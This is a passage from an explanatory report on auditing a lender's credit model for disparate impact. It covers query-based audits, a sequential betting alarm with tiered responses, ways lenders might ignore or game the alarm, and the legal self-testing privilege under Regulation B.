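Seeing the model's scores speeds up some audits because a score carries more information than a yes or no. For example, applicants who score 0.51 and 0.99 may get the same decision. On the Adult data, the parity audit needed 94 queries with scores and 77 with logits, the model's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. On the California data, logits cut the number from 2,349 to 708. But these audits test for a gap in average scores rather than in decisions, and the auditor has to choose a separate tolerance for it.

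The benefit was also uneven. For equal opportunity on the California data, using scores cut the number of queries from 2,711 to 1,060, but most audits using logits were inconclusive. On the Adult data, neither scores nor logits helped much.

The choice of measure mattered more than how often the checks ran. The researchers also trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy statistical parity. Its gap in selection rates was only 0.4 points, but its equal opportunity gap was 32 points. An auditor who checked only selection rates would have passed the model, no matter how often they checked.

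Querying lets an auditor check a model the day after an update, without waiting for applicants. It would not catch a fault caused by a change in who applies, because the pool of cases stays the same. A pass also covers only the model that the auditor queried, and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) deals with owners who later deploy a different one.

### What a full audit adds

None of these tests can show why group B's approval rate fell or whether the lender had a good reason. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only one part of auditing. Someone still has to choose what to audit, get access to the data, keep the auditor independent and make sure the results have consequences. They warn that a poorly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding problems that are harder to check, such as where the data came from.

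A continuous test is harder to make independent, because the lender holds the data and will usually run the test itself. An outside auditor who comes once a year can ask for the raw records and recalculate everything. A yearly report is also easier to publish than a lender's internal chart of the test's wealth.

A validity study tests whether a selection method predicts what it is supposed to predict. The federal hiring guidelines, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), don't require one unless the method has an adverse impact, so a measured disparity triggers the larger inquiry. That arrangement may not last. The EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

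For the constructed lender, the equivalent question is whether the new model predicts defaults better than the old one. Eight days after the update, it is too early to know which of the new loans will default, so a fast alarm does little to speed up this part of the work. An auditor can test both models on older loans, but the answer will be incomplete because those loans include only applicants approved under the old lending rules.

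Searching for a less discriminatory model also takes time. Upstart had already replaced its model by the time its monitor finished analyzing the alternatives. A lender that updates its model several times a year would have to search before each launch and keep the runner-up models ready.

### From an alarm to an audit

The lender can combine the two kinds of check by using the continuous test to decide when to run the full audit. It could set a different response for each level of betting wealth. The number of pairs is again based on the best fixed bet.

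| Wealth | Chance that a fair system ever gets there | Pairs needed | Extra refusals | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At most 20% | 72 | 11 | Staff run recent applications through the old and new models |
| 20 | At most 5% | 134 | 20 | The lender goes back to the old model and calls in an outside auditor |
| 100 | At most 1% | 206 | 31 | The lender reports the gap to its board or regulator |

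Going from a 5% to a 1% chance of a false alarm costs only 11 more refusals.

If only one update in a hundred causes a gap like this one, a wealth of 20 raises the probability that the system is unfair from 1% to roughly 17%. An alarm therefore doesn't mean the system is 95% likely to be unfair, which is a reason to start with responses that are easy to undo.

The staff would first check the records for mislabeled groups, missing applications and a change in who applied. Under the hiring guidelines, similarly, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if a special recruiting program has made a group's applicants atypical (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). In the constructed case, running the same applications through both models would point to the update within a day.

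Going back to the old model is the safest repair because it treats every applicant by the same rule. The lender loses the update's improvements, but only until the auditor finishes. At 75 extra refusals a month, keeping the new model during a two-week investigation adds 35 for group B, which is more than occurred before the alarm. With a test this fast, most of the remaining harm comes from the lender's own delay, so the rules for responding need deadlines.

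The lender can also reconsider applicants it refused. It turned down about 74 of the 134 applicants from group B, and the old model can identify the roughly 20 it would have approved. Many of them probably still want the loan after eight days, but after nine months most of the 675 such applicants will have borrowed elsewhere or given up. A special loan program for group B is riskier, because a new federal rule prohibits or restricts programs that target customers by race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

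### Ignoring the alarm, or gaming it

A manager who likes the new model's profits may dismiss every alarm as a fluke, and if the test is internal, nobody outside will know. The agencies that might once have asked are retreating from disparate impact enforcement. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also ended its enforcement of disparate impact claims. An agreement that names an outside recipient for each alarm, as Upstart's and Meta's agreements did for their periodic reports, would make alarms harder to hide.

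Restarting the test is a subtler way to avoid an alarm. Suppose the small lender updates its model every quarter and resets the bettor's wealth to 1 each time, arguing plausibly that it has a new system to test. A quarter's sixty pairs typically raise wealth to only about 3.8, so the lender could run one unfair model after another and seldom reach the 20 needed for an alarm. The auditor can prevent this by carrying wealth over between versions. The false alarm limit still holds, but the hypothesis being tested is now that every version has been fair.

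A lender could also steer the wealth directly. If the wealth is 15, a single pair in which only the applicant from group B gets a loan lowers it to 10.6. Staff who watch the wealth could approve a few extra people from group B whenever an alarm is near. That would be intentional treatment by group, which is why New Haven lost in *Ricci*, and it would leave the faulty model in place. Hiding the wealth from the people who decide on loans would make this harder.

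### Legal exposure from keeping records

A lender's lawyers may object to monitoring because a chart of rising wealth is a dated record that the lender had reason to know about a disparity. How much that matters now depends on the type of loan and the state. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized the rule it proposed in November 2025. Since 21 July 2026, its Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

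The rule may not survive. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop it on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the legal organizations representing them. Even if it does survive, mortgage lenders will still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. State laws are also unaffected. New Jersey's new regulations, for example, expressly apply disparate impact to lending (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

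Regulation B offers some protection to lenders that test themselves. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, neither an agency nor an applicant can use the results of a voluntary self-test to prove a violation of the act. If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps this privilege only by taking corrective action, such as offering credit to people it wrongly refused. Taking corrective action does not count as admitting a violation.

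But the privilege covers only tests that create new information. A lender may send fictitious applicants to its branches and keep the results private. Statistical analysis of existing loan files is not protected, which excludes every control chart and betting test on real applicants. Querying the model with invented applicants might qualify, since the rule allows for new methods that use fictitious applications, although its examples involve human testers.

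The other conditions also conflict with the purposes of monitoring. The privilege covers only voluntary tests, so a lender would lose it if a law or regulator required the monitoring. A lender also loses the privilege if it publishes its results, although it may show them to an outside auditor working on its behalf. The privilege doesn't apply in suits brought only under state law, where much of the remaining risk lies. Lawyers can also try to bring the work under attorney-client privilege, and the rule allows them to claim both.

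Avoiding monitoring gives a lender only limited protection, because the loan files themselves are not privileged and an opposing expert can run the same betting test on them years later. The files would show 675 extra refusals by the end of the first year if the lender had no monitor, compared with a few dozen if it had one and acted on it. In the second case, they would also show when the lender went back to the old model.
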